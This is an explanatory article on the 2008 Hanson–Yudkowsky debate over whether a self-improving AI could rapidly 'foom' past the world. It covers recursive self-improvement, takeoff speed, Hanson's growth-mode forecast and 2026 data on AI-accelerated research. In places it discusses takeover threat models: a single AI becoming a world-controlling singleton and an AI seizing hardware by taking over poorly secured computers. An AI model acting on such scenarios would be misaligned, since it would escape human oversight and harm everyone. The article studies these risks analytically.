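# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on whether AI could "foom"

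## The debate, its participants and the book

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was an exchange of blog posts in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They disagreed over whether one artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world before anyone could catch up. Most of the posts appeared in November and December on Overcoming Bias, a blog the two men shared. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published them as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

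Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and, according to Reason's author's note *Robin Hanson*, had worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had helped found in 2000 and which became MIRI in 2013. He studied "Friendly AI", the problem of building a powerful AI whose goals are good for people.

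The Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* entry describes the blog as dealing with the systematic mistakes people make and how to correct them. This focus made the disagreement more pointed, because both men wanted to reason as ideal Bayesians, updating their probabilities on evidence by the rules of probability theory. Robert Aumann proved that two such reasoners who start from the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's estimates must end up with the same estimate. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2013) points out that on this view a lasting disagreement is a sign that at least one party is irrational, though he doubts the premise of a shared prior. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore spent many posts on why they disagreed, as well as on AI.

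Much of the disagreement was about method. Yudkowsky recalled a conversation in Oxford in which Hanson proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates, an idea that had never occurred to Yudkowsky. Hanson relied on concepts that economists had tested on many cases of growth and innovation. Yudkowsky wanted to work out what causes intelligence to have its effects, and then ask what happens when those causes change.

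### Intelligence explosion, foom and takeoff

The idea in dispute was about four decades old. When Hanson seemed to credit Yudkowsky with it, Yudkowsky replied that he was "hardly its inventor" and named the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good had imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

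As a teenager in 1996, Yudkowsky gave the idea a simple numerical form, which Häggström retells. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and the researchers responsible are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling, which takes two years, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, so speed grows without limit within that time. By 2008 Yudkowsky had given up this argument. He now thought it silly to extrapolate from Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and he expected better software to matter more than faster hardware.

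Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a rise in an AI's ability that is very fast relative to human society and that the AI drives by improving itself. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes his prediction of "a fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant weeks or hours. He expected that the AI would soon be able to deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop. A *hard takeoff* is a jump from roughly human ability or less to overwhelming ability, too quickly for anyone to respond.

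Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how local an AI takeoff would be. In a *local takeoff*, one AI or one project pulls far ahead of everyone else. In a *distributed takeoff*, many parties advance together because they trade, copy or leak innovations. Hanson accepted that change could be fast, and said in 2011, "The issue is, how local will it be?" He thought the next great change might leave the world economy doubling every week to month, and he expected it to come from *ems* (whole-brain emulations), software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would.

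### The exchange, June to December 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky first clashed in June 2008. Hanson had posted on how rare innovations speed up growth, and on what earlier jumps in the growth rate suggest about the next one. Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with "Optimization and the Singularity", which he presented as a partial statement of his views. He argued that it was a mistake to extend the curve of economic growth past the arrival of an AI that redesigns itself. Hanson replied that his own analysis drew on long-tested social science, while Yudkowsky's drew on a new and untested theory. Both were about to travel, and the exchange stopped there.

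Hanson reopened the debate on 12 November with a thought experiment, "Fund UberTool?". A venture capitalist reads the business plan of a company that has found a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself and continue improving the tools until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade the investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The next day he offered the closest real case he knew, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computer tools could help to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. On 15 November Hanson argued that anyone who finds UberTool implausible should explain why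 a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would do better. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's results did too little to improve the abilities that had produced them.

The posts then came quickly. GreaterWrong (2008), a mirror of the site that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, has debate posts by him from 18, 19, 24 and 25 November. Hanson grew impatient for a direct statement of Yudkowsky's case and wrote one for him, "AI Go Foom". The book dates this post 10 November, but that must be a mistake, because the post opens with a passage that Hanson published on the 18th. The book places it before "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson's account of his own scenario, which *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom* dates to 22 November, so it most likely appeared between the 18th and the 22nd.

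Two guests also wrote posts. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, wrote two on Hanson's favoured scenario, including "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", and the economist James Miller wrote "Billion Dollar Bots". Of the 55 posts that the book prints before its postscript, Hanson wrote 27, Yudkowsky 25 and the guests three. The main run ended in December with Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreeing. Hanson's closing post was "What Core Argument?", and Yudkowsky replied with "What I Think, If Not Why".

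### What they agreed on, and the odds they gave

On 18 November, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. It could come by emulating brains or by direct "hand-coding", with a few big insights and many little ones. Mathematics and deep insight can beat trend-fitting and crude analogy, and long-term trends are some evidence, but not strong evidence. Some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence friendly. Hanson added that many people say silly things on the subject, and that it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite of what they say.

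They differed modestly over which route would succeed first. Hanson guessed emulation, which he thought was two to six decades away, and Yudkowsky guessed direct coding. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky did not dispute the second figure in the comments that the book prints under the post.

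Both figures are bounds, so the real gap may have been much larger, but even the smallest possible gap is considerable. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Moving from 1% to 10% would take evidence eleven times as likely if such a takeoff is coming as if it is not. Even a chance just under 1% that one machine will gain power over everyone is worth thinking about, and Hanson did not treat his low estimate as a reason to dismiss the question.

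The gap matters for safety because the two outcomes call for different precautions. If one AI can overpower everything else, it becomes, or installs, what theorists call a *singleton*, a single decision-making power with effective control over the whole world. No court, competitor or customer can restrain it, and the future follows whatever goals its builders gave it, including any mistakes, so they have to get those goals right beforehand. If thousands of AIs or ems hold comparable power, each still needs the others as suppliers and buyers, and one that breaks its contracts or attacks its neighbours faces others strong enough to resist. Bad values in one system would still do harm, but they would not determine the whole future.

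Hanson concluded that people who fear domination by one competitor should promote whatever keeps the competitors close together. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's first wording of this conflated dominance with unfriendliness. He used "unFriendly" to describe a system's final values and behaviour, and a mind far stronger than all others could be perfectly Friendly if it had no wish to kill people or order them about. He also doubted that a distributed takeoff would be safe for humans. Even then, he remarked in 2011, the process would leave behind one group, those with biological brains that nobody could upgrade.

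### The live debate at Jane Street

The two met again on Wednesday, 29 June 2011, at a private event at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. (LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* gives the date as "Wednesday June 30", but the 30th was a Thursday.) The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against.

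Before the debate, 45 people in the audience supported the motion and 40 opposed it; afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it. Hanson wrote that he had "won" (the quotation marks are his), because his side lost seven votes and Yudkowsky's lost thirteen. In total, twenty fewer people took a side after the debate. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific. In "Debating Yudkowsky", a few days later, Hanson wrote that the result probably revealed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

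In the same post, Hanson restated the dispute more precisely than either man had in 2008. He now thought it depended on how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. If a few huge ones remain, the team that finds one could build an AI that finds the next before its rivals do, and so on until the AI learns faster than the rest of the world combined. Hanson did not count the general advantages of silicon chips and self-modifiable code, because every competing team would have them. He listed six pieces of evidence that Yudkowsky had offered for big insights and replied to each.

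| Yudkowsky's evidence, as Hanson listed it | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| Human mental abilities share a strong common IQ factor. | Mating between similar people, tasks that help one another, or some general resource in brain chemistry could produce this without any special architecture. |
| People make many specific errors in reasoning. | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and it is unclear that biases cost people much in typical real choices. |
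| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees. | Humans accumulated insights through culture, which pays little until it has enough support from things like language and free hands. |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society. | Low-IQ humans cannot work at the top of society either, and nobody has reason to think they lack a special architecture. |
| The invention of science brought progress in many fields. | Science needed enough people in communication with one another. Brains did not change. |
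| Researchers on general AI focus on architecture and share little content. | They are a small community, and most AI researchers collect small insights. |

Most of these replies offer another explanation for the same fact, which weakens Yudkowsky's evidence but is not evidence that all the insights are small. Hanson's main support for that view was the research literature on innovation, which he read as showing that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Yudkowsky admitted that his argument was "not a very transferable" one, because it rested on his own understanding of cognitive science. The brain looked to him like a few major systems working together, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred little ones, and he expected the first prototype that really worked to have a large advantage immediately.

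### The 2013 book and its reviewers

MIRI's book runs to about 730 pages and is free to download. It contains the blog posts, a transcript of the Jane Street debate, two later posts by Hanson, a summary by the writer Kaj Sotala, and Yudkowsky's technical paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a more systematic restatement of his case. Each chapter ends with selected comments by the debaters, but readers have to follow links to the original posts to see other people's comments. The order is mostly chronological, but the June exchange comes after the opening posts of November, and Hanson's June posts on growth, which started the dispute, appear only in footnotes. The book also changes "Singularity" to "Intelligence Explosion" in the title of Yudkowsky's June post.

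Sotala wrote the summary after Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, asked for it in spring 2012. It rearranges the arguments by subject, and Sotala occasionally tests one. Yudkowsky had said, for instance, that evolution searches cumulatively while star formation does not, because a long-lived star has no effect on what the next star is like. Sotala objects that stars form from matter that earlier processes have shaped, so the contrast needs to be stated more rigorously.

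Häggström strongly recommended the book, found Sotala's summary fair but of little added value, and leaned somewhat towards Yudkowsky. He thought Hanson's forecast extrapolated from too few historical events and took too little account of their causes. But he also raised a version of Hanson's Engelbart objection that he thought Yudkowsky had perhaps not answered. A better word processor speeds up the research that produces the next word processor, yet this causes no explosion, presumably because writing takes up perhaps 2% of research time. Similarly, if thinking inside the AI makes up 90% of the work, making that part instantaneous still leaves the other 10%, which limits the speed-up to tenfold unless the AI also finds ways to speed up the experiments and logistics. Häggström accepted that it might, but asked why the same would not be possible for the word processor.

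Writing on Econlib in 2013, Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, agreed with Hanson that if superintelligence came at all, it would come gradually and in many places. He was surprised that Hanson accepted it would come. Caplan argued that clever people do not seem to make themselves cleverer, even when they devote their lives to studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. A commenter, jsalvatier, replied that clever people have no effective way to modify their brains, whereas a machine with access to its own source code would, and that a process that must stop somewhere may still stop very far above the human level. The first reply is hard to answer, and Hanson had already conceded its main point. In "Foom Debate, Again", published in February 2013, he fully granted that the ability of AIs to redesign their own minds would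 be a new factor. He denied only that one more new factor was likely to produce a foom, since dozens had come and gone over the last few million years and growth had jumped just three times.

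## Recursive self-improvement: Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky thought an AI's ability to redesign itself was unlike any of the dozens of new factors that had come before it, while Hanson treated it as one more of them. Yudkowsky argued in his June 2008 post "Optimization and the Singularity", reprinted in his and Hanson's book, that every process that had produced good designs on Earth had stayed nearly the same while it worked, but an AI that rewrites its own code would change as it worked.

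### The protected level

Yudkowsky measured a mind by its *optimization power*, the ability to find rare good designs or plans in a large space of possibilities. Randomly shuffling the parts of a car would almost never produce anything that could travel, so a process that reliably produces cars has a lot of optimization power. By this definition, natural selection also has optimization power, although it has no mind.

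He then distinguished the things a process improves, which he called the object level, from the process itself, the meta level. Natural selection produced immensely complicated cats by a simple procedure of mutation, recombination and reproduction. Better cats do not improve how selection works. A few inventions, such as cells, DNA and sex, did change the procedure, and biologists organize the history of life around them. Human culture follows the same pattern. Science leads to more science, but scientists' brains have the same main parts as the first farmers' brains. The discoverer of Bayes's theorem could not rewire his own brain to reason as an ideal Bayesian. Yudkowsky called the part that stays fixed the "protected" level.

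An AI that could rewrite itself down to its machine code could change every level of itself that did any optimizing. The laws of physics would stay fixed, but they do not search for better designs. Each improvement could make the AI better at finding the next one, so Yudkowsky saw no reason to extend earlier growth curves past that point.

Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to predict when the results would be milder. He expected no change from an AI too weak to improve itself. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, it would affect the protected level only slightly, and he could believe that the economy would double about every seven years, roughly twice as fast as now. Hanson replied that the largest jumps in past growth do not match changes at the meta level very well, and he based his own forecast on those jumps.

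### Five sources of sudden jumps

On 24 and 25 November Yudkowsky listed five reasons to expect an AI's progress to be uneven: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and "magic".

In a cascade, one development opens the way to another. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. Yudkowsky guessed that a similar cascade separated humans from chimpanzees, with a better ability to model others leading to better models of oneself, then to language, politics and a greater advantage for wit. Such progress can look sudden in the historical record even if natural selection never sped up. He admitted that it is very hard to predict what will cascade.

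An insight is knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Evolution tests small changes to existing designs, whereas a person who understands why an idea works can skip most of the search. Hanson agreed that insights differ in scope, but he thought their scope probably follows something like a power law, with many narrow insights and few broad ones.

Yudkowsky used "magic" to mean results that nobody thought to forecast. Victorians might have predicted flying machines, but not nanotechnology. A mind smarter than its makers that looked for ways to improve faster would probably find some they had not imagined. This is a good reason to widen the range of one's forecasts, but a weaker reason to expect rapid improvement, because people also fail to foresee obstacles.

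Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on cycles and recursion. A cycle is a regular cascade in which a process's output repeatedly becomes its input. In recursion, the process works on its own design. Whether such a loop explodes depends on what Yudkowsky called k, the average number of further improvements that one improvement triggers.

### The compiler and the reactor

An optimizing compiler is a program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and makes it run faster. Suppose someone runs one on its own source code. An ordinary compiler produces the same output however fast it runs, so it gains speed once and then stops. Yudkowsky therefore imagined a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimization. If it becomes 20% faster, it can try more of them, and he assumed (unrealistically, as he said) that 20% more work brings 20% more improvement.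 The first gain of 0.2 leads to another of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, then to 0.008, and so on. The compiler's speed goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.24 and 1.248, and the gains add up to a fixed limit:

1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

Here k is 0.2, and the compiler never becomes more than 25% faster.

Yudkowsky illustrated the opposite case with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms, and k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. On 2 December 1942 the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. The neutron count rose and levelled off each time until 3:25 p.m., when Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the count would now keep climbing. With k at 1.0006,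 the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes.

When k is 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. If k were 0.9994, the number would halve in about the same time, and every chain of fissions would eventually die out. Yudkowsky's point was that a smoothly changing process can cross a threshold beyond which it behaves quite differently.

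He also said that the comparison is imperfect, because a reactor repeats the same event with identical atoms and self-improvement does not. That repetition let Fermi calculate k beforehand. An AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code over and over, so each step needs a new invention. For software, k is at best a rough average, and it may fall as the easy inventions run out. The reactor shows that a threshold can exist, but anyone arguing for a hard takeoff must also give a reason to think an AI would stay above it.

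### "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff"

Yudkowsky made his case for a hard takeoff in two posts, "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December and "Hard Takeoff" on 2 December. He began with a bond that pays fixed interest. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings grow in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is the payment per year. If the owner buys more bonds with it, earnings grow in proportion to what has already accumulated, so dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt). In general, recursion replaces y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y), so the speed of progress depends on how much progress has already happened.

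Human progress has several levels. At the top are the brain's algorithms, which evolution built. Brains developed methods such as science, those methods produced knowledge, and people use the knowledge to solve particular problems, such as building a bridge. Evolution worked at a constant rate and improved brains steadily or a little faster, while brains that stayed constant produced technology that grew exponentially or faster. If an AI is asked to write a better version of an algorithm it uses to store memories, its solution can change its own algorithms at the top level. Yudkowsky thought that this feedback would make progress either stop almost at once or explode. Progress at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a narrow possibility he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

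The equations alone do not establish that. With dy/dt = my, growth is exponential for every positive m, whether m is 1% a year or 1% a minute. With diminishing returns, such as dy/dt = √y, progress can follow y = t²/4, which keeps growing without exploding. Only strongly increasing returns, such as dy/dt = y², take y to infinity in a finite time. Many growth laws therefore lie between a standstill and an explosion, and the keyhole is narrow only in the sense that few of the possible speeds would suit human beings. Yudkowsky did not claim that he could solve such equations for a real AI, because he expected too many bottlenecks and lucky finds. He based his case for an explosion on evidence about brains and hardware.

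The evidence about brains comes from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex six times. Yudkowsky inferred that the search for better brains had not run into diminishing returns up to the human level, even though evolution searches without understanding. This is good evidence that human intelligence is not a natural ceiling. It is weaker evidence about how the difficulty rises from step to step because, as he allowed, selection for better brains may have grown stronger in our recent ancestors, which could have kept progress steady even as the difficulty rose.

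On hardware, Yudkowsky compared neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second, with processors that ran at two billion cycles a second. He suspected that a medium-sized cluster with the right software could think much faster than a person. An AI could also acquire hardware suddenly, by renting it or by taking over poorly secured computers on the internet. Our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, that might raise k above 1, much as adding uranium does in a reactor. This argument assumes that the AI starts small, but the leading companies in 2026 train their models on clusters so large that nothing five thousand times bigger exists.

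Yudkowsky expected the fastest phase to begin when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers do. His example was an AI able to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

### EURISKO, Engelbart and UberTool

If self-improvement is so powerful, Yudkowsky had to explain why earlier self-improving systems had not taken off. One was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that worked with rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases". Some of its rules suggested new rules and could be applied to any rule, including themselves. EURISKO changed the example above to "investigate cases close to extremes". It also designed fleets of spaceships for the war game Traveller and became champion without having fought a human beforehand. Then it ran out of useful changes, even though Lenat helped prune its rules.

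Yudkowsky considered EURISKO more recursive than either humans or natural selection. He thought it stalled because it lacked insight and changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures, so each success led to too few others. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had his own theory of why it stalled, which had led him to Cyc, a huge hand-built store of everyday knowledge. Yudkowsky replied with a list of his earlier posts. Whatever the cause, EURISKO shows that a program needs more than access to its own rules to keep improving. But Yudkowsky offered no way to measure a program's insight before seeing whether it kept improving.

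Hanson challenged Yudkowsky's case with two examples of human tool-makers, an imaginary firm called UberTool and the inventor Douglas Engelbart. He thought that bursts in which tools improve one another usually run out quickly, and that at most three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

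In his reply of 26 November, Yudkowsky questioned how much of the relevant work Engelbart's tools could improve. He argued that most of the work of writing takes place in parts of the brain that a word processor can't help with. If Engelbart overestimated the share of work spent struggling with the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. Engelbart's team also took most of its technology from outside. A group that creates only 1% of the progress it uses can become 50% more productive and still advance only 0.5% faster. Yudkowsky suggested that the result would have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, or if UberTool had been a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work.

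This convincingly explains Engelbart's failure, but AI would still face the limit Häggström described unless it also took over the experiments and the rest of the work of improving AI.

### What counts as recursive

Hanson also asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture. He argued that many innovations have widened the range of things people can deliberately improve, and that each made it easier to improve everything else, but very few changed the growth rate. Yudkowsky answered that inventing farming and rewriting one's own source code are different enough to need separate names before anyone can argue about whether their effects are alike. He thought people underrate the brain's algorithms because they cannot observe those algorithms at work and rarely see them vary.

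He gave a more useful answer a few days later, in "Sustained Strong Recursion", where he proposed a test in which you change the accumulated output of a process and see what happens to its speed. He guessed that if engineers at the chip-maker Intel had to use computers from 1998, the doubling time of computing power would rise from 18 months to 19, and that if they received sealed computers from 2018, it would fall to 17. But if the engineers were software running on the chips they design, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 2⁶ = 64 times as fast.

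Hanson objected that this gave no dividing line between a "tremendous" effect and a "fractional" one, and that the model left out things that even the simplest growth models include. He was right that recursion becomes a matter of degree, but the test at least makes that degree measurable, and it applies to an AI company as well as to Intel.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) put the question in more economic terms. If an AI uses its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, how much more thinking can it then do? He called this the return on "cognitive reinvestment" and described three possible answers.

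| Return | Argument for it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1, a "fizzle" | Each equal gain in performance costs exponentially more computing power. | Self-improvement soon stops, and life goes on mostly as before. |
| k slightly above 1, a "combustion" | The world economy already grows this way, and a single AI adds little to it. | Growth speeds up gradually, until the economy doubles every month to year. |
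| "Prompt" k far above 1, an "explosion" | Unlike people, an AI can reinvest in larger, faster and better-designed minds. | One system improves greatly before it needs any new chip factories. |

Yudkowsky attributed the "combustion" view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. An example of the "fizzle" is an AI that gains log w from w units of work and reinvests the gain. For w = 1,000, with natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908 and the second 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing.

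The word "prompt" comes from fission reactors, where most neutrons are released at once but about 0.6% appear later, when the products of fission break down. Without these delayed neutrons, Fermi's reactor would have had a k of only 0.9946, so its growth depended on them and the neutron count took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's growth would likewise depend on how long each round of improvement takes. A rewritten program can take effect at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

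Yudkowsky also collected past cases, which do not follow one law. Exponentially more computing power gives an unchanged chess program only linear gains in its rating. Yet with better algorithms, the program Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing speed that IBM's Deep Blue needed to reach about 2,700. He proposed that each side write down its curves for returns on investment and state which historical observations would refute them. This was an advance on 2008, but he left the curves as an open problem. He added that he was not arguing by analogy from uranium to AI, since a capable AI might try to get around an obstacle and uranium bricks do not.

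### AI research by AI, 2025–2026

Recent figures from AI companies allow a partial test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this record for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

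A loop with k above 1 could cause such a change, but so could other things. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offered a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it released a single model containing two years of ordinary human research, and then used spare computing power for larger training runs. If this is right, progress should slow once the backlog runs out, whereas a strong loop would speed it up further. The two straight lines that Cotra and colleagues fitted to the data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

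Pretraining loss also misses progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post that gives Anthropic's own loss curve. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier acceleration to about when developers began to use more reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. In Yudkowsky's terms, this acceleration looks more like an insight than a cycle, since a new method can produce a jump without any feedback.

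*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from someone at METR that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. This favours Yudkowsky's view of how strong the feedback could be. He expected software to matter more than hardware, because an AI can improve software without waiting for a factory.

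On the other side, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete inside AI companies with extrapolations from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes. This resembles Engelbart's problem, in which a tool can do very well on the visible part of the work and still leave most of the research to people.

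None of this shows that k is above 1 for AI improving AI. Faster progress by people and AI together would not show it either, because Yudkowsky already put k above 1 for human knowledge in 2008, when people did all the thinking. His Intel test would be more direct, but the loss curves don't include the comparison it needs. A company could make that comparison by giving some of its research teams last year's model and measuring how much more slowly they improve the next one.

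The largest training runs take three to four months by gw's estimate, so even with k above 1, gains that need a new run would take far longer than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky had in mind. Reinforcement learning and better use of existing models might shorten the cycle. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

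In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post of 3 December 2008 included in his book with Hanson, Yudkowsky described programmers who only partly understand intelligence and use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this less likely than an AI that improves itself, and said it would count as a partial miss for him. The development of language models up to 2026 looks much like this path. He ruled out a longer version, in which programmers push the AI past the smartest humans and it keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings well enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

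## Growth modes and brain emulations: Hanson's forecast

Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up progress enormously, but he estimated the size of the jump from the history of the world economy. He divided that history into *growth modes*, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Fire, writing, computers and thousands of other inventions added to growth without changing that rate for long. Farming and industry did change it, and Hanson thought another such change might be close.

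### From doubling times to a forecast

Hanson gave his figures in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. About two million years ago there were some 10,000 of our protohuman ancestors, and by 10,000 years ago there were about four million people. That 400-fold rise took between eight and nine doublings, each lasting roughly a quarter of a million years. The farming population then doubled about every 900 years, and world output now doubles about every 15 years.

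| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 |

Suppose the next jump falls in the same range. Dividing the present doubling time by 60 and by 250 gives:

15 years ÷ 60 = 0.25 years, or about three months

15 years ÷ 250 = 0.06 years, or about three weeks

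Hanson's article nevertheless gives the new doubling time as a week to a month. The explanation is probably in the working paper behind it. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In the version he revised in 2000, the curve he preferred had industry still gathering speed, towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and 250 gives 38 days and 9 days, which is close to a month and a week. (Industry would then be 144 times as fast as farming, not 60. Dividing by 144 and 250 narrows the range to about 9 to 16 days.)

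The change would be extremely fast by either calculation. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay Hanson wrote in 2004, describes an example in which the world economy grows by 6% in 2040. Growth in 2041 is barely distinguishable from a normal fluctuation. It then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. This was the gradual version, modelled on the arrival of industry, and Hanson thought a jump like the one to farming would be even more sudden. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore both expected an upheaval within a few years of its first signs. But in Hanson's forecast the whole economy speeds up, and in *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post from June 2008, he expected the change to create only moderate inequality.

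Hanson's curve fits the past well, with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a single, constantly accelerating curve that reached infinity in 2004. He also tested his model by leaving out all data after 1900. It still gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but it forecast the twentieth century poorly, predicting that output would grow 22-fold when it actually grew 37-fold. He concluded that the model predicted growth rates more accurately than dates.

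The forecast depends on only two past jumps, or three counting the change from growing animal brains to growing human populations, and the oldest figures are rough guesses about prehistory. Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series stopped, and Hanson gave a probability of 1/4 to 1/2 that it would not continue roughly as before.

### Trends and causes

Yudkowsky thought this approach was wrong for the question. In *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he accepted that people planning a familiar kind of project should take the "outside view", ignoring its details and asking how similar projects turned out, because planners are usually too optimistic. He also accepted that engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they understand each part precisely. A self-improving AI would have no close precedents and no precisely understood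 parts. For such cases he recommended a "weak inside view", which means working out the causes and drawing only rough conclusions where the evidence is lopsided.

Yudkowsky argued that a trend in what a process produces is a poor guide once the process changes, and he used Moore's Law as an example. He would not have bet against anyone who extended the graph from 2008 to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips. If minds running a million times as fast replaced those engineers, he would expect progress to speed up, however steady the graph had been until then. In June he had also complained that Hanson seemed to predict a one-month doubling time whether the next big invention was superintelligence or a drug that raised IQ. Hanson replied that his estimate was an overall one, made without knowing which invention would come next, and that different inventions might well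 bring different rates.

Hanson rejected the idea that he relied on surface features while Yudkowsky looked at deep causes. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" he pointed out that all reasoning about new things keeps only some details, and that the right ones depend on the question. A hammer's colour matters if you want to hang it on a wall, and its weight matters if you have to carry it. For a system that grows mainly by gaining knowledge, he trusted the concepts of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tried out over decades.

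Yudkowsky replied that calling human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" almost settles the argument in advance. Later, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he called this problem "reference class tennis". One person compares AI with farming and industry, while another compares it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a very poor record. The outside view gives them no way to decide which comparison is right.

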